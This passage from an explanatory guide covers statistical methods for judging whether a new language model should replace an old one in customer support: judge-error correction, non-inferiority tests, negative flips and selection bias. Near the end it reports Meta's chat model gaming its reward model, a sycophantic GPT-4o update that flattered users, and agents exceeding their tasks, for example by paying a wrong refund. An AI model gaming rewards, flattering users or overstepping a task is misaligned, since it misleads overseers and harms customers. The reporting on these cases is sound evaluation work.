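Even for that measure, the false positive rates are rough estimates because they come from 14 wrong answers in the internal set and eight in HotpotQA. The 90% interval for the 38% figure runs from 19% to 58%. Some of the judge's errors may come from its instructions, which let it accept an answer that gives one of several options, while the assessors had decided to fail such answers when the question asked for a list.

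#### The results and the choice

The table gives each candidate's estimated gain in correct answers over Claude 3 Haiku, in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

| Candidate | Internal questions | HotpotQA | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | 8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Finalist |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | 7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Too slow |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | 6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen for most work |
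| Qwen3-235B | 9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | 5.6 (1.7 to 9.7) | Finalist |
| Nova Pro | 5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | 6.8 (2.5 to 11.4) | Finalist |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | 5.5 (2.0 to 9.3) | More style faults |
| Nova 2 Lite | 4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | 4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen for files |
| Nova Lite | 0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | 2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) | No clear gain |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | 3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | No clear gain |
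| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Worse |

Verint's written rule was to reject a model only if it was measurably less correct than Claude 3 Haiku. Nova Lite and Gemma weren't, but the team rejected them anyway because it couldn't be confident that they were better. In practice, the team applied a stricter rule that required proof of improvement.

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the highest scores, but it was in the top price tier and unavailable in three of the four non-US regions the team listed. Qwen3-32B was available in all four and was the cheapest finalist. It took a median of 0.62 seconds to answer an internal question and gave an "I don't know" response 3% of the time, compared with 1.06 seconds and 12% for Claude 3 Haiku.

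#### How far the labels support it

The analysis assumes that the judge has the same error rates for every model. With 14 wrong internal answers spread over a dozen models, the team couldn't test this. Casey and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable because their judge is given reference answers, and accept that a judge without them would need more testing. But under this assumption the correction can't change the order of the models. Verint could use the labels to choose a good measure and widen its intervals, but not to detect a candidate whose wrong answers the judge accepted unusually often.

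The sizes of the gains are also doubtful. The calculation starts by assuming each answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, which pulls all the estimates towards 50%. On the internal questions, the judge passed 73.5% of Nova 2 Lite's answers. The team's method adjusts this to 55.9%, with a 90% interval of 50% to 63%, while the plain formula gives about 68%. The team's method also shrinks the differences between models, so Qwen3-32B leads Nova 2 Lite by about 5 points in the published estimates but by about 16 with the plain formula.

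The internal set was also small, although its exact size is unclear. The paper reports 51 questions, but one model's refusal rate of 1.06% implies at least 94 answers.

#### Rewriting the prompt

The team also compared five rewritten prompts for Nova 2 Lite with the prompt written for Claude 3 Haiku. The one from Amazon's prompt optimiser scored 3.3 points lower on HotpotQA, and two manual rewrites made no clear difference. The two from MIPROv2, an automatic optimiser, scored 8.0 and 6.6 points higher on the internal questions. The intervals for both gains exclude zero, although the team concluded that no rewrite brought a significant improvement.

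Neither gain carried over to HotpotQA, and both prompts made the model refuse more often. On internal questions, refusals rose from 2% to 6–8%. This may be because half of the questions in the training data came with the wrong source text, which made "I don't know" the correct answer. The team concluded that the old prompt transferred surprisingly well.

### Prediction-powered inference

A company can avoid assuming that the judge treats two models alike by measuring its average error on each model separately and subtracting it. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as *prediction-powered inference*. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the formula for a model with N answers that only the judge has scored and n answers that people have also graded:

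estimate = (average judge verdict on the N answers) + (average of human verdict − judge verdict on the n answers).

Suppose the judge passes 83% of the candidate's 400 answers. Staff then grade the candidate's answers to another 100 tickets and pass 82 of them, while the judge passes 84. The judge's pass rate on these tickets is two points too high, so the corrected estimate is 83 + (82 − 84) = 81%. This correction works whatever the reason for the judge's error, as long as the 100 tickets are a random sample of the same traffic.

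If the judge is inaccurate, the second part of the formula varies so much from sample to sample that the company would do better to ignore the judge. The usual remedy is to average this estimate with the plain pass rate from the human labels, giving the first a weight of λ and the second 1 − λ. The best weight is

λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(judge)),

where Cov is the covariance between the two sets of verdicts and Var is the variance of the judge's. The more closely the judge tracks people, the more weight its verdicts get.

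Suppose the judge alone has graded 400 answers, both the judge and people have graded another 100, and the judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Here is how precisely each method would estimate the current model's pass rate.

| Method | Standard error |
| --- | --- |
| Correction formula | 5.3 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, full weight | 3.9 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | 3.5 points |
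| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (0.43) | 2.9 points |

In this example, the correction formula is less precise than the human labels alone. It uses two error rates, each estimated from only part of the sample, and then divides by 0.70, which magnifies the errors. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the formula is more precise than a random sample of labels only if the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's is above 0.5, and here it is 0.375. The weighted method is therefore the better choice for a company with 100 fresh labels on a model.

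*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two approaches more formally. Landesberg and Narayan report that it reaches a similar conclusion, with much narrower intervals for the second approach.

The correction formula has an advantage when the labelled answers aren't a random sample. Suppose staff deliberately label extra bad answers, so that only half of the labelled answers are good. The judge's average error on the labelled answers changes, but the share of bad answers that the judge passes stays the same, so the formula still works. Lee and colleagues prefer the formula for this reason.

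### Causal Judge Evaluation

Many judges give a score, such as 73 out of 100, and converting it to a pass or a fail loses information. Landesberg and Narayan's Causal Judge Evaluation uses the scores themselves. It takes a small sample scored by both the judge and a trusted grader, and fits a curve that predicts the trusted grader's score from the judge's. In the basic version, the predicted score never falls as the judge's score rises. Another version also accounts for the length of the answer.

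In a test of the method, five systems answered 4,961 questions from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The systems were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with different instructions, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to give poor, confusing answers. GPT-4.1 nano was the judge. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, was the trusted grader, or "oracle".

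No person graded these answers, so the experiment shows how well a cheap model's scores can predict an expensive model's. The correction would not remove any preference that the two OpenAI models share. In real use, people would normally be the trusted graders.

#### Rankings and intervals

The researchers varied the number of questions from 500 to 5,000 and the share with GPT-5 scores from 5% to 100%, and repeated each combination 50 times. On average, the version that used length put 94.4% of pairs of systems in the right order, and the basic version 91.8%. Using the raw judge scores alone put 90.9% in the right order, so the correction improved the ranking only slightly. Four of the ten pairs include the deliberately bad system, which any reasonable judge should put last. The paper's headline figure of 99% comes from its largest sample, with GPT-5 scores for 5% of the answers.

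The correction mattered far more for the margins of error. The 95% intervals calculated from raw judge scores never contained the true value, because a large sample narrows the interval without removing the judge's bias. In the running example, the usual interval for the candidate, with 332 passes out of 400, runs from 79.3% to 86.7%, which also excludes its true rate of 90%.

Using the fitted curve as if it were exact raised coverage only to between 15% and 52%. To reach about 95%, the researchers refitted the curve on many resampled versions of the data and added the average remaining error, a step also used in prediction-powered inference.

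The reweighted logs described earlier put 37% to 47% of pairs in the right order, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Even for the copy of the original model, whose answers should all have had equal weight, errors in the calculated probabilities reduced the log's effective sample size to about a quarter of its actual size.

#### Checking each new model

The researchers fitted the curve on the original Llama model's answers and then checked whether it held for the other four systems. For each one, they tested whether the difference between GPT-5's score and the predicted score averaged zero. Three systems passed. For the fourth, which was deliberately bad, the predictions were 31 points too high on a 100-point scale, but the ranking was still correct, with that system last.

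Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per model for this check, which is enough to detect an error of 31 points but not an error of 3 points. With pass-or-fail verdicts like those in the running example, the average difference has a standard error of about 4.7 points with 50 labels and 2.4 points with 200. A candidate could therefore pass the check even if the judge's bias accounts for its whole lead.

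The researchers also found an average error of 6.5 points when GPT-4o mini judged its own programs. They advise against letting a model judge itself without this check.

#### Against the correction formula

In a separate experiment on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena answers, Landesberg and Narayan compared their method with the correction formula. Both methods' intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Their method's intervals extended 1.5 points either side of the estimate, while the formula's extended about 13.5. The judge was weak, with an average difference of 0.41 between its true and false positive rates, so the formula more than doubled every error.

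They then changed the mix of labelled examples so that it no longer matched the test data. When the share of positive examples moved from about half to 30% or 70%, their own method was wrong by 14 points. The formula's average error stayed below 0.7 points, as Lee and colleagues had predicted.

### The limit on saving labels

Judge verdicts are cheap, so a company might hope that enough of them would make human labels almost unnecessary. Dorner and colleagues prove that they can't. However many verdicts it has, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

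1 / (1 − r²),

where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's verdicts on that model's answers. For the current model in the running example, r² is 0.375 and the limit is 1.6, so 100 labels can never be worth more than 160. For the candidate with fluent mistakes, the limit is about 1.2.

They also prove that r² is at most one half when the judge agrees with people no more often than the evaluated model is right, so the judge can at most halve the number of labels needed. If a candidate model answers 90% of tickets well and the judge agrees with people on 88% of them, a company that would need 1,000 labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it.

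The proof assumes pass-or-fail verdicts, a random sample of labels, a judge that agrees with people at least half the time, and a method that is right on average. It also uses the judge's agreement with people as a measure of its ability, which makes sense only if judging is about as hard as answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit for prediction-powered inference rises from two to four. A judge that sees the help article and an approved reply could be that accurate. Sampling easy and hard tickets separately may also help, though in the researchers' experiments it rarely saved more than half the labels either.

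High agreement between a judge and people doesn't guarantee that using the judge will reduce the number of human labels needed. People pass 86% of the current model's answers, so a judge that passes every answer agrees with them 86% of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good.

In experiments on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (chat answers), the possible reduction in human labels was often well below a factor of two. It stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, and exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. These models are now old, but the mathematical limit doesn't depend on them.

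The limit matters most to a company when the candidate is a new frontier model. A frontier judge can save more human labeling when the candidate is a small, cheap model that makes many obvious mistakes.

### Allowing for uncertain error rates

With few labels, a judge's estimated error rates can be far from the truth. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this error by first using the labels to calculate a 75% interval for each error rate. It then looks for the combination of model quality and error rates that best explains all the human and judge verdicts, keeping each rate within its interval.

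On two datasets of harmful or offensive text, this method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Grouping the answers by how confident the judge was, and estimating the error rates separately in each group, raised the reduction to as much as 30%. Because the error is squared, a 30% reduction makes the typical error only about 16% smaller. The gains were largest with few labels. In exchange for the lower error, the method introduces a small bias, which collecting more judge verdicts won't remove if the intervals exclude the true rates.

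A company may only want to know whether a model meets a fixed standard. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the standard into the pass rate that the judge would report, and then add a margin for the uncertainty in the error rates. Suppose the company wants at least 85% good answers. With error rates of 90% and 20%, a model exactly at that standard would get a judged pass rate of

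0.20 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 79.5%.

With 100 human labels and 400 judged answers, limiting the risk of wrongly approving a model to 5% adds a margin of about 6 points, so a model needs 343 passes. The candidate has only 332, although its true pass rate, estimated with the formula, is 90%.

Feng and colleagues found that their test was less likely than some versions of prediction-powered inference to approve a model that deserved it. They defend their test because the judge's error rates appear explicitly in it, which shows how good a judge has to be. In their comparison, a test given the judge's true error rates did better than every practical method, so much of the difficulty lies in estimating those rates.

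### Choosing which answers to label

A random sample, especially a small one, can be unrepresentative by chance. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) uses other language models to help find a more typical sample before people start grading. These models score every answer, and the company measures how closely the judge's scores correlate with theirs. It then draws 20 random samples and picks the one whose correlation is closest to that of the full set. People grade only that sample.

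This method reduced the average error by 18.7% and the number of labels needed by 32.5% compared with ordinary random samples. On one medical dataset, it would have saved up to $1,041.67 in experts' fees. The method estimates how well a judge's scores correlate with people's, which helps a company decide whether to use the judge at all, but the paper doesn't test it on pass rates. It works only if the answers on which the models disagree are similar to those on which the judge and people disagree.

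A company can also choose the mix of good and bad answers to label. Lee and colleagues suggest grading a small first batch, such as ten good and ten bad answers, to get rough error rates for the judge, then using those rates to calculate which kind needs more labels. For the current model in the running example, the best mix is about 18% bad answers, close to the 14% that a random sample would contain. For the candidate that makes fluent mistakes, it is about 26%. Staff can't tell which answers are bad before reading them, but they can grade more of the answers that the judge marked as bad and record how often they picked from those and from the ones it passed.

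### How many answers to label

The number of labels needed depends mainly on how small a difference the company needs to detect. The table shows the standard error of the estimated difference when the current model's true pass rate is 85.7% and the candidate's is 82.5%, as in the reversed example. The last column assumes unlimited judge verdicts and the best weighting.

| Labels per model | Human labels alone | With the judge |
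| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 100 | 5.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 200 | 3.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |

The true difference is 3.2 points. For a difference of that size to be statistically significant, the standard error has to be about 1.6 points, which takes roughly 1,000 labels per model without the judge and 730 with it. These figures assume the two sets of labels are independent, so staff will usually need fewer labels if they grade both models' answers to the same tickets.

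Lee and colleagues give an example in which the model's true pass rate is close to zero and about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide. For the current model in the running example, the correction formula would need more than 300 labels for the same precision. Estimating the pass rate from human labels alone would take fewer than 200.

With only 100 labels per model, the company could still miss the fault that reversed the ranking. It would have about 14 bad answers from the current model and 18 from the candidate. Even if the judge's true pass rates were 20% for the current model's bad answers and 50% for the candidate's, the difference would be statistically significant slightly less than half the time. To get 50 bad answers from the current model, staff would have to grade about 350 of its answers, chosen at random.

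Landesberg and Narayan also give a rule for dividing a fixed budget between labels and judge verdicts. For pass-or-fail verdicts it becomes

labels / judged answers = √( (1 − r²) / r² × cost of a judged answer / cost of a label ).

If a label costs 100 times as much as a judged answer, the best use of the money at the current model's r² of 0.375 is about one label for every eight judged answers, or 50 labels for 400 tickets. The standard error on the current model's pass rate alone would still be about four points, which is more than the difference the company is trying to measure.

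## When a score justifies the switch

Suppose the company trusts its judge enough to act on the verdicts. The candidate has 332 good answers and the current model has 320. Whether that lead is enough depends on why the company wants to switch. A candidate that costs more should be better than the current model, while one that costs less may only need to be nearly as good. If customers or other software rely on particular answers, the company may want the candidate to succeed on every ticket that the current model already handles well.

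### Better, no worse, or the same on every ticket

The two totals don't show how many tickets changed. Suppose they break down as follows.

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current model passes | 302 | 18 |
| Current model fails | 30 | 50 |

The candidate improves 30 tickets but gets 18 wrong that the current model gets right. Those 18 are *negative flips*. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, count them as a share of the tasks the old model got right, which here is 18/320, or 5.6%.

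On the other 352 tickets the verdicts agree, so *McNemar's test* uses only the 48 that changed. If the models were equally good, a changed ticket would be as likely to improve as to get worse. The test statistic is

(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3.0,

and it has to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. An exact calculation puts the probability of a split at least this uneven at 11%. The same counts give the margin of error for the three-point gain:

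standard error = √(30 + 18 − (30 − 18)²/400) / 400 = 1.7 percentage points.

The 95% interval therefore runs from −0.4 to +6.4 points. If the company ignored that both models answered the same tickets, the interval would be wider, from −2.4 to +8.4.

| Claim | What the company needs | Result on the 400 tickets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The candidate is better | The whole interval lies above 0 | Not established |
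| The candidate is less than 2 points worse | The whole interval lies above −2 | Established |
| The candidate is right wherever the current model is | No negative flips | False on 18 tickets |

Medical researchers call the claim in the middle row *non-inferiority*, and they call the largest acceptable loss, here two points, the *non-inferiority margin*. The FDA, the US drug regulator, gives the same outcome as an example in its guidance *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The estimate favours the new drug, and the trial shows that it is non-inferior but not that it is superior. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) recommends testing for non-inferiority, the weaker claim, when a new model has advantages that its score leaves out, such as a lower price.

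A candidate can also be non-inferior even when it is very likely worse than the current model. Suppose the company tests 4,000 tickets and finds 160 improvements and 200 negative flips. The candidate is one percentage point behind, and the interval runs from −1.9 to −0.1. This is within the two-point margin, but the company can be fairly sure that it is losing some quality.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) points out that a non-significant difference doesn't prove two models are equally good, because the test may have been too small to detect a real difference. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) calls the new model "comparable" to its predecessor wherever an exact McNemar test finds no significant difference. This includes difficult prompts about hate, where the share of acceptable answers fell from 90.4% to 82.7%. The fall may be due to chance, but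 a company that accepts a drop of at most two percentage points couldn't have approved the switch on this result.

Small tests also reject good candidates. If the two models were equal and 12% of tickets changed, as here, the candidate would pass a two-point margin on 400 tickets only about one time in five. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the company would need about 2,350 tickets.

### Choosing the margin

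The company has to fix the margin and the confidence level before it sees the results, or it can pick a margin that its favoured model passes and a level that suits its claim. Published work differs on the level. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) uses 90% intervals for non-inferiority, while *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, uses 95%. A 90% interval for the 400 tickets runs from +0.2 to +5.8, which excludes zero, so a company that chose the level afterwards could claim that the candidate is better.

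No general rule gives the right margin. Europe's drug regulator, the EMA, asks researchers to justify it for each medical situation. A support company can start from money:

break-even loss = saving per ticket / cost of a bad answer.

If the candidate saves 5 cents per ticket and each extra bad answer costs $2.50 in staff time, the switch breaks even when the bad-answer rate rises by 0.05/2.50, or two percentage points. The acceptable increase should be smaller if bad answers also drive customers away.

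The judge's errors make non-inferiority easier to establish because they shrink the measured gap between the models. If the judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones from either model, a real loss of 2.8 points looks like a loss of 2.0. A company willing to accept a real loss of up to 2 points should therefore set a margin of 1.4 points on this judge's scores.

The FDA has a similar concern about drug trials. If the established drug had no effect in a trial, a new drug that matched it might be useless too. The FDA calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference *assay sensitivity*. A support company can check its own test by including a deliberately weakened system, such as the current model with the help articles removed. If that system also passes as non-inferior, the test can't distinguish good support from bad.

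Small losses can add up over repeated switches. A company that replaces its model once a year and accepts a two-point loss each time could lose ten points in five years without any replacement failing its test. It can guard against this by comparing each candidate with a fixed quality target as well as with the current model.

### When a flip is only chance

A model that gives a different answer on each run can produce flips even when the two models are equally good. Suppose both models pass a certain ticket 70% of the time. If the company runs each model once, there is a 21% chance (0.7 × 0.3) that the current model passes and the candidate fails, and the same chance of the reverse. If 86 of the 400 tickets were like this, the company would expect about 18 negative flips and 18 improvements by chance.

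The total score also varies from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at a set of programming tasks by three models in two agent systems. Single-run scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. The candidate's three-point lead is within that range, although scores on support tickets that need only one reply may vary less.

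*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) measured how often a single run is misleading. It compared ten runs each of two small models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 2,000 exam questions with one run of each at temperature zero. The single runs showed 329 changes, 83 of them unreliable, and missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes.

Cacioli estimates that three runs per question are enough for good reliability, which here means how well the runs separate easy questions from hard ones across the whole set. Three runs are not enough to prove that two models differ on a single ticket. If the current model passes a ticket all three times and the candidate fails it all three times, a Fisher exact test still puts the probability of a split that extreme arising by chance at 10%. With five runs each, the probability falls below 1%, though a company that checks hundreds of tickets needs stronger evidence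 for each one.

Repeated runs are mainly useful for finding out which tickets changed. If the company has enough new tickets, using the same number of runs on those gives a better measure of the overall difference.

### Gains and losses in three GPT upgrades

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) is the most thorough measurement of negative flips in commercial models. Xu and Wu sent each of 900 test items 50 times to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name. The items came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following precise instructions).

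An item counted as reliably changed only if its pass rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant after a correction for the number of items tested. As a check, the answers were shuffled between the two models 1,000 times, and in at least 95% of the shuffles no item met this rule.

| Upgrade | Test set | Change in score | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
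| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| 5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| 5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
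| 5.4 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In all nine comparisons, some items got reliably better and others got reliably worse. A company that looked only at the total scores would have approved the switch in six of them, even though between 4.4% and 8.3% of the items in those six got reliably worse.

Xu and Wu also picked one run per item at random to see what a single test would have found. These single runs produced 175 negative flips across the nine comparisons. Only 87 were reliable losses, 8 were on items that had reliably improved, and the rest were on items with no large change or too little evidence. The single runs missed 115 of the 202 reliable losses. If the support tickets behaved similarly, about nine of the 18 negative flips would be real, and the company would have overlooked other real losses.

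Results on ordinary support work may change less than this, because Xu and Wu chose test sets on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail. They rejected several popular sets in which most items were too easy or too hard to show a change. A company whose tickets are mostly password resets would probably see fewer flips.

#### Strict and loose scoring

IFBench has two official checks for an answer, a strict one and a loose one that ignores some differences in surface format. The strict score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, while the loose score fell by only 0.04, so nearly all of the loss was in exact formatting.

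Which score matters depends on whether software or a person reads the answer. Suppose the model sorts tickets and the product's software expects the single word "billing". If the candidate writes the word in bold, the software can't route the ticket, so the strict score is the right one. In a reply to a customer, a bold word does no harm. The company can report both scores and check whether changing the software would make the answers that fail only under strict scoring usable.

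### Toloka's test on enterprise workflows

In a test closer to business use, described in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, the AI data company Toloka had agents attempt 711 workflows five times each, in areas such as airline service, logistics and human resources at a bank. Each agent read records and policies and then changed a database, and a program checked whether the final database was exactly right.

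OpenAI's two new models did worse than GPT-5.5 on the same tasks. At the medium setting for reasoning effort, Sol scored 3.7 percentage points lower and Terra 8.7 lower. At the highest setting that Toloka tested, the gaps were 4.0 and 6.7 points. The earlier upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 had raised the score by 3.0 points.

Sol beat GPT-5.5, however, on seven of the eight public agent tests that Toloka collected. Toloka's scores generally agree with a public index of agent ability, but individual models typically differ from the trend by about nine points. That variation hides a four-point loss, which shows up only when both models do the same tasks.

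Toloka then looked for tasks that one model completed at least four times out of five and the other at most once. Across the four comparisons, the old model did better on 123 of these tasks and the new model on 30. In about two thirds of the 123, the new model either did more than the task required, such as opening a duplicate case, or recorded a wrong value. In one, it correctly calculated a refund of $662 but then paid $697. A judge that read only the model's reasoning could have passed that answer.

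Toloka sells evaluation services, so it benefits if companies distrust public rankings. It tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and the newer models in July, and it can't rule out a hidden change in OpenAI's service between those dates. But it checked its own grading for faults, found five suspect tasks, and reports that removing them changed no result by more than 0.2 points. The results are less certain for other kinds of work, because Toloka tested only six business areas and Sol improved in one of them, manufacturing.

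### Predicting which tickets will flip

A company could avoid many negative flips if it knew in advance which tickets to keep with the old model. Sheng and Lu tried to predict these flips from signals available while the models run, such as the new model's confidence and how far its word probabilities differ from the old model's. They tested small open models on six sets of questions about general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

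No signal worked best in every case. The new model's confidence was the most useful signal on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while changes in word probabilities added the most on harder mathematics and code. The ranking also varied between upgrades, and combining signals rarely worked better than using the best one alone. Sheng and Lu used some of these signals in a trial system that sent risky questions back to the old model.

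Most support companies couldn't copy that system, because several of the signals come from the model's internals, which providers of hosted models don't give access to. Sheng and Lu also ran each model only once per question, so some of the flips they tried to predict might not recur in another run. A company can more easily route tickets by type, as in the earlier example of deletion requests.

### A decision rule with limits

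Since one total can hide losses, the company needs a rule with several conditions, written before the test. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses for live experiments. It includes *success metrics*, which should improve, and *guardrail metrics*, which mustn't fall by more than a set margin. It also includes checks for significant harm and for faults in the experiment. The support company could adapt this rule as follows.

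| Part of the rule | Measure | Condition for switching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main outcome | Good answers on all tickets | Less than 2 points worse |
| Limit | Good answers to deletion requests | Less than 5 points worse |
| Limit | Replies that reveal another customer's data | None |
| Cost | Price of the model plus staff time | Lower than now |
| Speed | Response time for the slowest 5% of tickets | Under 4 seconds |
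| Check of the test | New answers from the current model | Pass about as often as its stored answers |

A candidate has to meet every condition, so a large gain on the first can't make up for failing the second. The candidate from the earlier sampling example would fail because it did 20 points worse on deletion requests, even though it did better overall. GitHub set a similar limit on missed credentials, and Verint dropped models that couldn't produce the required format before comparing quality.

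A limit of zero needs more evidence than 400 tickets can provide. If none of the candidate's 400 replies reveals private data, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 750 leaks a month on 100,000 monthly tickets. The company should add test tickets designed to provoke leaks and, if it can, use separate software to block replies that reveal private data.

Schultzberg and colleagues work out how using several conditions affects the risk of error. If the company would switch because of an improvement in *any* of four measures, it has more chances to switch by mistake, so it must use a stricter test for each. If a candidate must pass *all* of its guardrails, the tests don't need this correction, because a candidate that breaks a limit still has to pass the test for that limit. But each added guardrail makes a good candidate more likely to fail. A good candidate with a 90% chance of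 passing each of five independent guardrails passes all five only 59% of the time, so the company needs either more tickets or fewer guardrails.

Cost comparisons should account for the number of tokens each model actually uses as well as the price per token. Xu and Wu found that GPT-5.6 Sol used 36% more tokens per request than GPT-5.5 on IFBench but 12% fewer on SuperGPQA. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, which compares compressed programming models, divides each model's energy use by the number of tasks it solves, so a model that uses little energy but often fails gets no advantage. It excludes a model if another solves more tasks and uses less energy per solved task.

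Such savings also vary between runs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* counts a method as more efficient than another only if it is non-inferior in quality and the whole 95% interval for the difference in their use of some resource shows a saving.

If the current model is about to be retired, the company has to choose among the candidates even if none passes. It can use the conditions its choice failed to decide which tickets to send to staff.

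### Picking the best of many candidates

A company that tests ten candidates and picks the highest score will usually overestimate the winner, because the top score tends to combine real quality with good luck. Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement on a fresh test set:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

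Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains, h² is the share of the variance in those gains that comes from real differences, and κ depends on the number of candidates and is about 1.54 for ten. Suppose the real quality of ten candidates has a standard deviation of 1 point, and chance adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, as on the 400 tickets. Then σ is about 2, h² is about 0.25, and the overstatement is (1 − 0.25) × 2 × 1.54 = 2.3 points. On average, the winner appears 3.1 points better than the typical candidate but is really only 0.8 points better.

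Testing a single candidate doesn't avoid the problem if the company looks closely at a candidate only when it passes. Suppose a candidate is actually two points worse than the current model, and the test has a standard error of two points. The candidate will come out ahead about 16% of the time, and when it does, its apparent gain will average about one point.

Tuning prompts on the test tickets inflates scores in the same way. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that software had tuned for eleven open models. They found that the winning prompt's score on the items used to choose it could be too high, and that reporting this score sometimes changed the conclusion about whether tuning had helped. To correct for this, they split the items repeatedly, use one part to choose among the finished prompts and the other to score the chosen prompt,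 and average the results.

For a support company, the simplest remedy is to compare the winner with the current model on the second set of tickets suggested earlier for prompt tuning. Holding back those tickets makes the first comparison less precise. *Post-Selection Distributional Model Evaluation* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) offers an alternative that uses all the data for both steps but widens the intervals to compensate. By the paper's formula, a company that picks one of ten candidates and accepts a 10% error rate gets narrower intervals from splitting the data if it can hold back more than about 36% of it.

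The company can use the second set as a fresh test only once. If the winner fails and the company revises the prompt and retests on the same tickets, those tickets have become part of the selection too. A company with a busy product can draw new tickets every month, so the main work in replacing the set is having people label them.

### Whether offline gains appear in use

Even a carefully measured gain matters only if customers benefit from it. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were checked against real use, but they concerned misbehaviour, not general quality. *CharacterFlywheel* reports a more direct comparison for Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After the public launch in July 2024, Meta released eight new versions of the model and tested each against the previous one in a seven-day live experiment, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

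Seven of the eight versions raised engagement, which Meta measured as breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and depth (how much their users interacted with them). The largest gain in breadth was 8.8%, in version 14.

Version 12 was the exception. Before the release, Meta compared it with its predecessor using a *reward model*, which Meta had trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. On conversations from real users, the reward model chose version 12's answers 70.7% of the time, the best offline result of any release, but in the live experiment breadth rose by only 0.05% and depth fell by 2.9%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, had chosen version 12's answers only 43.7% of the time.

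Meta had used reward models to train the chat model, and concluded that version 12 had learned to raise its reward scores in ways that users didn't value. Its use of emojis had also risen sharply. Meta now treats win rates above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. That threshold is based on one failed release, and a company that buys a finished model hasn't trained it against its own judge. But the company can create the same problem by rewriting the candidate's prompt until the judge gives it a high score. If two judges disagree as sharply as Meta's did, that is a good reason to read the answers before going further.

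More engagement doesn't always mean better answers. A customer who has to send five messages instead of two counts as more engaged but is getting worse service, so a support company needs other live measures, such as whether the customer comes back with the same problem.

#### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o even though it had passed both offline tests and live experiments. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version was too sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

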